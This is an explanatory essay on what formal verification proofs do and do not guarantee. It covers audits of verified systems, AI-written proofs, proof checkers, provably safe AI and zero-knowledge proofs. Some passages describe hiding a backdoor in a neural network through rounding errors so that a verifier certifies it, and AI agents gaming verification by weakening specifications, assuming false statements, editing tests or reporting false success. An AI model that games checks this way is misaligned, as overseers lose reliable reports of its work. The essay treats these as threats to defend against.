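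Eleven bugs were in or around the shim layer, a thin piece of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. For instance, Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but Chapar used a type of connection that allows this, and a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but users could still lose newer data when it did not.

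One of the eleven bugs is hard to classify. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server that tried to update it ran out of a type of memory and crashed. The function responsible came from proved code, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the layer beneath the proved code, but a user might reasonably say the proved part failed.

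Two bugs were in specifications. One of Chapar's checks could never fail, because it tested a condition that the program had just established. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines so that the server would carry out a repeated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. If the request were a bank transfer, the money would go out twice. IronFleet's developers already knew that their specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

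The other three bugs were in the verification tools. The prover packaged with IronFleet could not start because the package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. The program that ran the prover did not detect the prover's crash message and reported success. Together, these two bugs let any program pass verification, including one that asserted a false statement.

IronFleet's faults lay outside the core of the verifier, the part that does the logical reasoning, but cores can fail too. In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, according to Openwall (2026). Three days later a researcher traced the error to a bug in the kernel. Lean (2026) released a correction the same day and explained that a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s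 Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then described a separate bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems in real use, and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones are larger, do more and have far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, raised a different objection, that verification should be compared with other methods given the same resources. None of these audits made that comparison, so they don't show whether proof takes fewer resources than other methods to make software reliable.

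Proved code is likely to be more reliable than unproved code because a bug in it survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first.

### Proofs that the build skipped

A proof also has to be run, and rerun when the code changes. In 2026 a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library. The company Cryspen had promoted it as offering "the highest level of assurance" (quoted in Symbolic Software, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, 2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, and one of these caused decryption failures in software used by the messaging app Signal.

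The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them. One is in the specification of a step that expands compressed numbers in ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. Zero should expand to zero. In the simplest case, the standard adds 1, divides by 2 and rounds down, which gives 0. The specification added 1,664 instead of 1, which gives 832. The code that users run followed the standard.

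The code contradicted its specification, and the error survived because the build settings made the prover accept the relevant file without checking it. An attempt to finish the proof would have failed and revealed the error, because no valid proof can show that code meets a specification it contradicts. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even a finished proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

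Another file contained a lemma, a small intermediate theorem, stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. A 12-bit number can be as large as 4,095, but a single bit holds only 0 or 1. Cryspen's status page listed the file as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". The build did not check the file's proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process in the project that checked them.

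Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* before Symbolic Software published these three errors. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, that the company documents what it has proved for each module, and that every change must pass verification again. The last claim is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip proofs.

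Bhargavan's longer record with HACL* is more persuasive. This older verified library, which Firefox and Linux use, has about 135,000 lines of code generated from proved sources and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code, about 1.3 per cent of the total. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

Neither side is neutral, since Symbolic Software sells security services and Bhargavan wrote the faulty specification, but anyone can check the arithmetic that gives 832. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, although the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically. A further paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), reports gaps in hax, the tool that translates libcrux's code into the form the prover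 reads.

### Rounding errors in neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks are vulnerable to differences between exact and rounded arithmetic. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. A computer using this format therefore calculates (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ as 0 instead of 1.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose a car should brake when a network's output y is above zero. The developer adds a unit u that computes the expression above, and changes the rule to "brake if y + 1,000u is above zero". In exact arithmetic u is 1, so a verifier certifies that the car brakes for every image with y above −1,000, which could be every image the car will see. But u is 0 on the road, so the car ignores any obstacle for which y is negative.

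Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used a more elaborate version of this trick to hide a back door that a leading verifier missed. They also found that simply changing the network's parameters by tiny random amounts defended against their attack, but they expected other attacks to get round this defence.

Honest developers can get false certificates too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard started with ordinary trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched the slightly altered versions covered by the certificate for one that the network would misclassify because of rounding error. They found such images, even though the verifier had certified that none existed.

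A verifier that always rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up gets correct bounds on a network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds may not hold for the deployed network, whose rounded output depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They built networks that detect this order and behave differently because of it, and these misled every verifier they tested. The 2026 competition showed that even the best current tools occasionally report false proofs.

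### VIPER, a chip sold as proven

The best-known dispute over what a proof covers concerns VIPER, a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence research station designed in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, explains that existing chips were too complex to specify completely. VIPER was deliberately simple, and it stopped and signalled an error if, for example, a signed sum was too large to store.

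The designers described the chip at four levels. The top level states what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The major-state level breaks an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory. The block level describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit. The gate level lists the logic gates that the manufacturers would build. A complete set of proofs would have connected the gates to the top level, but the actual evidence was patchy:

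| Link | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Proof by hand | Invalid, because the major-state description contained errors |
| Top level to corrected major states | Machine-checked proof | Complete, but not part of the final argument for the chip |
| Top level to blocks | Machine-assisted analysis | Unfinished; the designers inspected the results by eye |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case |
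| Gates to physical chip | Tests of the chips | Outside the reach of proof |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the machine-checked work. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) describes the completed proof, which covers all 24 routes an instruction can take through the phases. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps of logic, and it exposed mistakes that had gone unnoticed in the hand proof. In one, the major-state description checked whether an instruction was legal by looking at the previous instruction. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof.

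In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn (1988) worked out what the blocks do for each type of instruction but did not finish the next step, proving that this matches the top level. For additions, subtractions and comparisons, the results were neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. Cohn also warned against careless use of the word "verification".

That same spring, an advertisement for seminars promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Kershaw, who led the project, had been more careful in one respect, writing in 1987 that proof in the mathematical sense is not meaningful for an object that can wear out. But the same page of the report stated that formal techniques had shown the design implies the top-level specification, which was more than anyone had proved.

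NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a company that had verified a processor of its own. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that VIPER had been extensively simulated and informally checked but not formally verified. They also criticised the top-level specification for leaving out several safety features, such as the one that stops the chip when memory fails to respond, and for never establishing that the "add" instruction adds signed whole numbers correctly. They reported no fault in the chips. In a foreword, Kershaw remained confident in the design but conceded that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device.

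Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER technology and sold development tools for it, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misled it. The Ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no judge ruled on what a seller promises by calling a chip "proven".

In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) interpreted the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Cohn, Brock and Hunt expected an unbroken chain of formal reasoning, while the designers were content to fill gaps with simulation and expert inspection. A buyer could easily have taken the advertisement to mean that the chip had no design faults. Buyers could not have checked for themselves, because the gate-level designs were trade secrets and Brock and Hunt learned some of the facts only by interviewing the designers.

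### Two objections to program proofs

Critics doubted program proofs long before these audits. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use the result, which brings mistakes to light. They argued that program proofs would never earn the same trust because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read. Defenders replied that a machine can check every step, however long the proof. People would then have to read only the specification, and many projects could share a few well-tested checkers.

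In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) argued that logic can prove things about an algorithm, which is abstract, but only observation can show how a physical machine behaves. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and misrepresented the goals of verification. Others pointed out that engineers also calculate a bridge's strength from a model, and that the calculation is useful even though steel can rust.

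The defects from four of the audits bear on both arguments:

| Audited software | Proved code | Specifications, models and proofs | Unproved code around it | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues), wrong-code bugs only | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
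| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of these 39 defects, 27 were in unproved code. The zeros in the first column depend partly on how the auditors classified cases such as Verdi's memory crash. They also come from only a few projects, most of them open to inspection. Still, the auditors of CompCert and the distributed systems tried hard to find bugs in the proved parts.

The defenders of formal verification have a stronger case than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis about the proofs themselves. Nobody could have checked a million steps of logic about VIPER by reading them, and the hand proof was the one that turned out to be wrong. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, reported the CompCert result. But their objection that proofs need readers applies well to specifications. The wrong ML-KEM formula stayed in a public repository for 18 months before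 Symbolic Software publicly reported the error.

Fetzer's critics were right that specialists did not claim to have proved facts about physical objects, but the VIPER advertisement made that claim to buyers a few months before Fetzer's article appeared. The audits also show that worn-out parts are only one way a machine can differ from its model. Networks also repeat messages, disks stop halfway through a write, memory runs out and processors round their results. Proof is still useful, because a mistake in a protocol would cause failures even on a perfect machine. The auditors looked for such mistakes in the proved systems and found none.

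### Where the remaining risk lies

An autonomous vehicle depends much more on its unproved parts than a server does. Its proofs rely on the three assumptions Fulton and colleagues identified, about perception, other road users and the equations of motion, just as Chapar's proof relies on the assumption that messages never arrive twice. Testers can easily repeat a network message, but they cannot stage every street scene or, as the wet-road example showed, every road surface.

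Fulton and colleagues also recommend monitoring these assumptions while the system runs, but what the system should do when a check fails is less clear. In their video-game experiments, they penalised a learning program whenever it attempted a move that the safety monitor had to block. The program played worse and did not learn to stay away from danger. It did much better when it could learn a new model of what its actions do and derive new safety limits from that model, but Fulton and colleagues describe these experiments as exploratory. They also warn against assuming that a safety property still holds after a small change to a system, and give the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example.

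Sellers advertise the part they have proved. The audits found most of the defects in connecting code, specifications and build settings. Passengers never see these, and buyers would have to know about them before they could ask. A fleet operator could ask some useful questions without knowing any logic, such as which files the proof leaves out, and could request the record of the last complete run of the proofs. Symbolic Software's search suggests that Cryspen could not have produced such a record from its automated builds.

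## Checking a proof without trusting its author

A fleet operator that has the proof can run the checker on its own computer, so it doesn't need the developer's records. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof's author was honest, competent or human.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication while finding those two prime factors takes some searching. Someone looking for a proof may have to invent an invariant or an intermediate theorem, and no general method is certain to find a proof. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

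Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down around 1637. A prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude had written a version of the proof in Lean. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion tokens of output, and Lean then checked every line mechanically.

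AI systems suit proof writing because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Progress has been quick. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a version of Claude that could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

Solvers can supply checkable proofs too. If a solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can substitute them and see. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to inspect, and this is usually the answer that supports a safety claim, because it means that no violating run exists. A proof certificate fills the gap. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example, which one can read as four rules about two switches, x and y:

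1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

The solver claims that no setting obeys all four rules. Its certificate adds two lines, each with a list of the rules to apply:

5. x is on (rules 1 and 2). If x were off, rule 1 would force y on, which breaks rule 2.
6. Contradiction (rules 5, 3 and 4). Since x is on, rule 3 forces y on, which breaks rule 4.

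The certificate lists which rules to apply and in what order, so the checker never has to search. The checker can then be small enough for researchers to prove it correct, even though the certificates can be huge (the largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes). Such certificates would also have helped the judges of the neural network competition catch false proofs.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula turned this imbalance into a security method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The method lets a computer run a program from a stranger:

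1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read only this part of the memory".
2. The sender supplies the compiled program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer reads the program and generates a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof proves exactly this formula. If it does, the computer runs the program.

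Suppose that the policy allows a program to read only a table of ten numbers, each 8 bytes long, starting at address 1,000. The program reads entry i at address 1,000 + 8i, after testing that i is between 0 and 9. The formula is then

0 ≤ i ≤ 9 → 1,000 ≤ 1,000 + 8i ≤ 1,072

which is easy to prove. If an attacker deletes the test from the program, the generated formula loses its first half and becomes a claim about every i. That claim is false for i = 10, so no valid proof of it exists, and the old proof no longer matches. The recipient's computer rejects the program without any information about who sent it or who altered it. A digital signature would only have identified the sender.

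The recipient also chooses the property, so the seller cannot prove something true but unimportant instead. However, the policies in this early work mostly covered how programs use memory, which experts can define precisely.

The recipient still has to trust the policy, the checker, the description of the processor and the program that generates the formula. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel put the generator in a commercial version at 23,000 lines of C. He proposed describing the processor's instructions in the logic itself and proving safety directly from that description, so that the generator would no longer need to be correct.

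### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

For two decades, few developers used such methods because writing the proofs cost too much. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with the company Theorem that removed much of this cost. In the project, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

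The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with random inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

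Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proofs. They are about 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, which took 11 person-years. The seL4 proof established much more about its code, however, since a library can return wrong answers without crashing.

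Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs that random testing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote corrections, so the theorems for these libraries cover only the corrected versions. Older copies still contain the bugs.

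Each condition in the theorem leaves something out:

| Condition | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 named entry points | Functions that these test programs never call |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for another processor |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes and a fixed amount of memory | Larger files and other memory limits |
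| A single thread, with all code linked into one file | Applications that run several threads or load libraries separately |
| A model of Linux and the processor | Behaviour of the real system that the model lacks |

The processor matters most to ordinary users, because most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM chips, not RISC-V. Their copy of the library is a different binary, built by a compiler that may have its own bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program. Leip notes that x86 instructions are harder to model but far more widely used.

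Proving facts about the binary has a large advantage over proving them about the source code, because the compiler no longer has to be correct. One model of the processor also works for programs in every language. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees but considers the remaining trusted base "still huge", since the descriptions of the processor and of Linux both need checking.

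#### What people still have to read

A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 25 years to read 180 million lines. People therefore have to concentrate on the theorem's statement, the models of the processor and Linux, and the checker. Anthropic made this easier by starting from existing tests, which the libraries' testers had written for another purpose. It is also publishing its trusted components, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the specifications of the programs it could not prove. It has invited outsiders to verify the work, and they can rerun the published proofs without trusting Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits from the result.

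A November 2026 project by Google DeepMind shows how much reading can remain. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. This is 250 times shorter than the proofs, but 26,000 lines of mathematics would still take a specialist weeks to read. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

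Sometimes not even experts can be certain that a specification is right. Anthropic's researchers also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter behaves. The proof removed the need to test the code against that description, but only testing could show whether the description matched the standard interpreter, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, which leaves roughly 850 differences, all known edge cases.

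### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker accepts any theorem that follows from its assumptions, even a useless one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from research on AI tools that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a tool the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool's translation required x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true. Similarly, a braking theorem that assumed b > 0 in one place and b < 0 in another would apply to no car, and a checker would accept any conclusion drawn from those assumptions, including that the car always stops.

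Such errors are common when AI writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite one agent that got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level statements to pass Lean's checks, but only 60.5 per cent expressed what the original meant. In another case, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but readers can check the example about 3ˣ themselves.

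For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program called a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. This check works because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says and can state it in one line. A buyer of a self-driving car has no agreed statement of "this car is safe" to compare with the developer's.

Keles argues that making proofs easier to produce also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a claim of verification. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, and readers could reasonably assume that the result was not trivial. Keles estimates that AI may have multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, and wants people to replace the phrase with a statement of what was proved, such as "the developer proved that this program never crashes on these inputs."

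### Checkers that trust neither solvers nor AI agents

The checker is also part of the trusted base. Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. In November 2026, Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, reported an attempt to build checkers that depend on as few unproved tools as possible. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed them.

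In the threat model, a list of what could go wrong, Philipp treats every agent as possibly mistaken or dishonest. An agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, insert a command that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove, edit the tests, or report a success that never happened. In support, Philipp cites earlier research in which an AI system learned to pass verification by assuming a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Philipp also treats solvers as unreliable, because Z3, which many verifiers use, has had dozens of bugs that could make a false proof pass.

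For most types of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They proved one correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and the other, which is faster, in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Verus relies on Z3, so a wrong answer from Z3 could in principle have led Verus to accept a faulty checker. To rule this out, Philipp had the agents modify Z3 to produce a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and then ran the new checkers on these certificates.

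The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to Z3. This took about as long as the original verification. But 3,533 of the queries, or 95 per cent, came from verifying the three checkers themselves, and the rest came from small example programs. So Philipp says the result does not predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

Philipp's comparison with existing tools revealed errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, read 010 in base eight, where it means 8. Given the statements "x₈ is true" and "x₁₀ is false", with the 10 written as 010, it treated both as being about the same variable and accepted a proof that they contradict each other. A new solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, and so produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Philipp's own checker for that format accepted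 the proof, because it could confirm the reasoning but could not detect that Sundance had solved the wrong problem.

#### The specification as the weak link

Philipp tested the system by planting defects in it. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary programs around them, which enforce rules such as "agents may not change an approved specification", let defects through in six ways. In one case, a checker had passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof did not cover the code that prints it. Philipp fixed these gaps but acknowledges that planted defects reveal only weaknesses that someone has thought of.

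A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specification, compared with about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code that the agents wrote. Another 8,500 or so lines, mostly for input and output, are largely not covered by the proofs, and no person has read them either. Philipp relies on tests and on comparisons between separately written versions, and publishes a list of everything that still has to be trusted.

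Reviewing the specifications was difficult. The specification of Verus's internal language failed four of six reviews before Philipp approved it, even though the system's own tests had all passed every time. AI agents did many of the reviews, and nearly all of these agents used the same model, so they may miss the same errors.

Even the approved specifications leave gaps. The theorem about one checker guarantees that the solver's answer is right if the checker accepts its certificate. A checker could satisfy this theorem and still secretly copy its input to an outsider, or reject valid certificates from a particular competitor. Philipp concludes that no tool can decide whether a specification is adequate, and that people should now focus on that question.

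### Can proofs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to use the same imbalance to control AI systems more capable than people. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). People may be unable to follow such a system's reasoning or judge its motives. But a simple program can check a proof even if a hostile author wrote it, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore require an AI system to deliver every program or machine design with a proof that it meets a human-written specification, and refuse to use anything without one.

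David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, developed this into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. These correspond closely to the model, environment assumption and property in ordinary verification. The framework also allows weaker results, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

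Critics object mainly to the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to rule out the harms people fear most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of how it could affect a human body than biologists can provide. Social harms are even harder to specify. No one has a formula for "this chatbot does not manipulate its users", and reasonable people may disagree about whether a particular conversation fits that description. Keles makes a related point about ordinary software. Engineers can specify a car's engine precisely, but no formula defines a good seat, and software likewise becomes harder to specify the closer it gets to its users.

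The supporters' best reply is to choose narrower specifications. A proof could show that the software confining an AI system has no exploitable errors, or that a chip stops working without regular authorisation. It would not need to cover everything the system might do to the world. Developers have proved similar properties for seL4 and the 123 libraries. These properties would make an AI system harder to steal or misuse, and would make it harder for the system to escape. They would not prevent harm through channels that people leave open on purpose, such as the system's conversations with users.

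The supporters expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and by late 2026 it has done so for software, within about three years of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. The critics' objection still mostly holds, because the large proofs of 2026 concern mathematics and software, which already consist of symbols. Proofs about aircraft and cars still depend on assumptions about sensors, pilots and road surfaces that no checker can test. A better prover would not help with these assumptions, although AI might help engineers build better models of the sensors, pilots and road surfaces.

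### Who gains from a checkable proof

In the market described earlier, lying about a proof is profitable unless buyers detect about 92 per cent of false claims. If makers publish their proofs and buyers trust the checker, buyers can detect close to 100 per cent of invalid proofs. They need a computer and some technical help, but they don't need to understand the proof. An unknown company can then compete with a famous one, because buyers can confirm that its proof is valid without relying on its reputation.

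A maker of bad systems can respond by proving a weaker property. When proofs took years, even a modest theorem showed that the maker could afford expert staff. Now that an AI system can write a proof in days or weeks, a maker can cheaply attach a valid proof of a weak property to almost any product. Buyers who know only that a proof exists would therefore learn nothing about the product's quality.

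Necula's arrangement offers a solution because the recipient writes the policy. An association of taxi fleets could publish a specification stating the property to be proved and the assumptions to be used, such as the maximum braking strength a car may count on in the rain, and accept only proofs that meet it. Members would share the cost of the few specialists who write the specification, and any member could then check a manufacturer's proof by machine. Passengers and cyclists would benefit only if the association included the harms they fear in the specification. The manufacturer would also have to hand over the program and the proof, which many companies prefer to keep secret.

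## Proving that a secret system obeys a public rule

A manufacturer that hands over a proof instead of its program can still give away much of the design, because the proof follows the program step by step. Cryptographers have developed tools that let a manufacturer prove a statement about a program while keeping the program secret.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article, argues for such tools in computer systems that approve loans, grant visas and choose taxpayers for audits. It argues that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the decisions are fair. Most people cannot read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. If the program learned its rule from data, the code shows only the learning method. An audited taxpayer also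 cannot tell whether the published rule or an official's whim was the reason for the audit. Publication can also help tax cheats avoid audits, or expose trade secrets and personal data.

The 2017 paper "Accountable Algorithms" proposes that an authority fix its rule in advance, lock it in cryptographically, and later prove that it applied this rule in every case. The paper calls this procedural regularity and shows how the US diversity visa lottery could achieve it. It also notes that a program can be verified to match its specification even if that specification is unlawful or bad policy.

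Legal scholars were slow to take up zero-knowledge proofs. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) found only a few dozen mentions of them in legal scholarship and two works that discussed them in depth, one of them the article by Kroll and colleagues. It describes a data firm, TargetSmart, that showed its source code and client information to a potential investor under a confidentiality agreement, and later alleged in court that the investor represented its chief competitor and had leaked the information. The agreement let TargetSmart sue, but it could not undo a leak. Bamberger and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could prevent such leaks, though they are not neutral, since one of them, Shafi Goldwasser, co-invented the technique in 1985.

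### Sealed numbers and random challenges

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a seller wants to convince a colour-blind buyer that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. The buyer holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A seller who can see a difference will always be right. One who can't has to guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the buyer is convinced but still does not know which ball is red.

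To prove something about a secret program, the manufacturer first has to fix what the secret is. A cryptographic commitment does this. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope: nobody can see the contents, and the sender cannot change them later. A common form is

C = gᵛ × hʳ

where v is the secret number, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public. In a simple version, the computer keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. This makes it impractical for the sender to find a different v that gives the same C.

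Suppose a car travels 10 metres before its brakes engage and 45 metres while braking, and the manufacturer wants to keep both figures secret. It publishes a commitment to each. Multiplying the two commitments adds the numbers inside, so anyone can compute a commitment to the total, 55, without learning the total itself. The manufacturer must prove that this total is at most 80 metres, the range of the sensor. One way is to write the spare 25 metres in binary (11001), commit to each digit, and prove in zero knowledge that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they encode 80 minus the total. A number encoded this way cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 80.

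The buyer learns that the numbers in the envelopes add up to at most 80, but not whether they are the car's real figures.

### Model checking a system nobody sees

Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, extended this idea from single numbers to whole systems. Their method has four steps:

1. Both sides know the specification, written in temporal logic.
2. The manufacturer publishes a commitment to the secret system, which consists of its starting states and transitions.
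3. The manufacturer publishes a ranking function, which serves as the proof certificate.
4. The manufacturer publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the ranking function is valid for the committed system, and anyone can check it.

A ranking function is a kind of countdown. One of the test systems is the handshake that opens a connection between two computers. The first computer sends a request and waits for a random time of up to 63 steps. If it gets no answer, it asks again and waits up to 127 steps, then a third time for up to 255 steps, and then gives up. The property is that it never waits forever. While it waits, the ranking function is

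V = 513 − 256 × (attempts already failed) + (steps left to wait)

V is at most 576 when the first wait starts, and it falls by one at each step. If that wait ends without an answer, V is 513, and the second wait starts with V at most 513 − 256 + 127 = 384. V is 257 when the second wait ends and at most 256 when the third starts. V is a whole number that falls throughout the waiting and never goes below zero, so the waiting must end.

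The verifier must be sure that no transition of the secret system breaks this countdown. In the explicit-state scheme, both sides list every possible transition that would break it, such as one from a waiting state with V = 257 to a waiting state with V = 300. The manufacturer constructs a polynomial that equals 1 at each transition the system has and 0 at every other, commits to it, and proves that it is 0 at every transition on the list. One short proof covers the whole list because, for example, a polynomial is 0 at both 2 and 5 exactly when it is divisible by (x − 2)(x − 5). The scheme needs a one-off setup based on a secret number that nobody may keep, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs.

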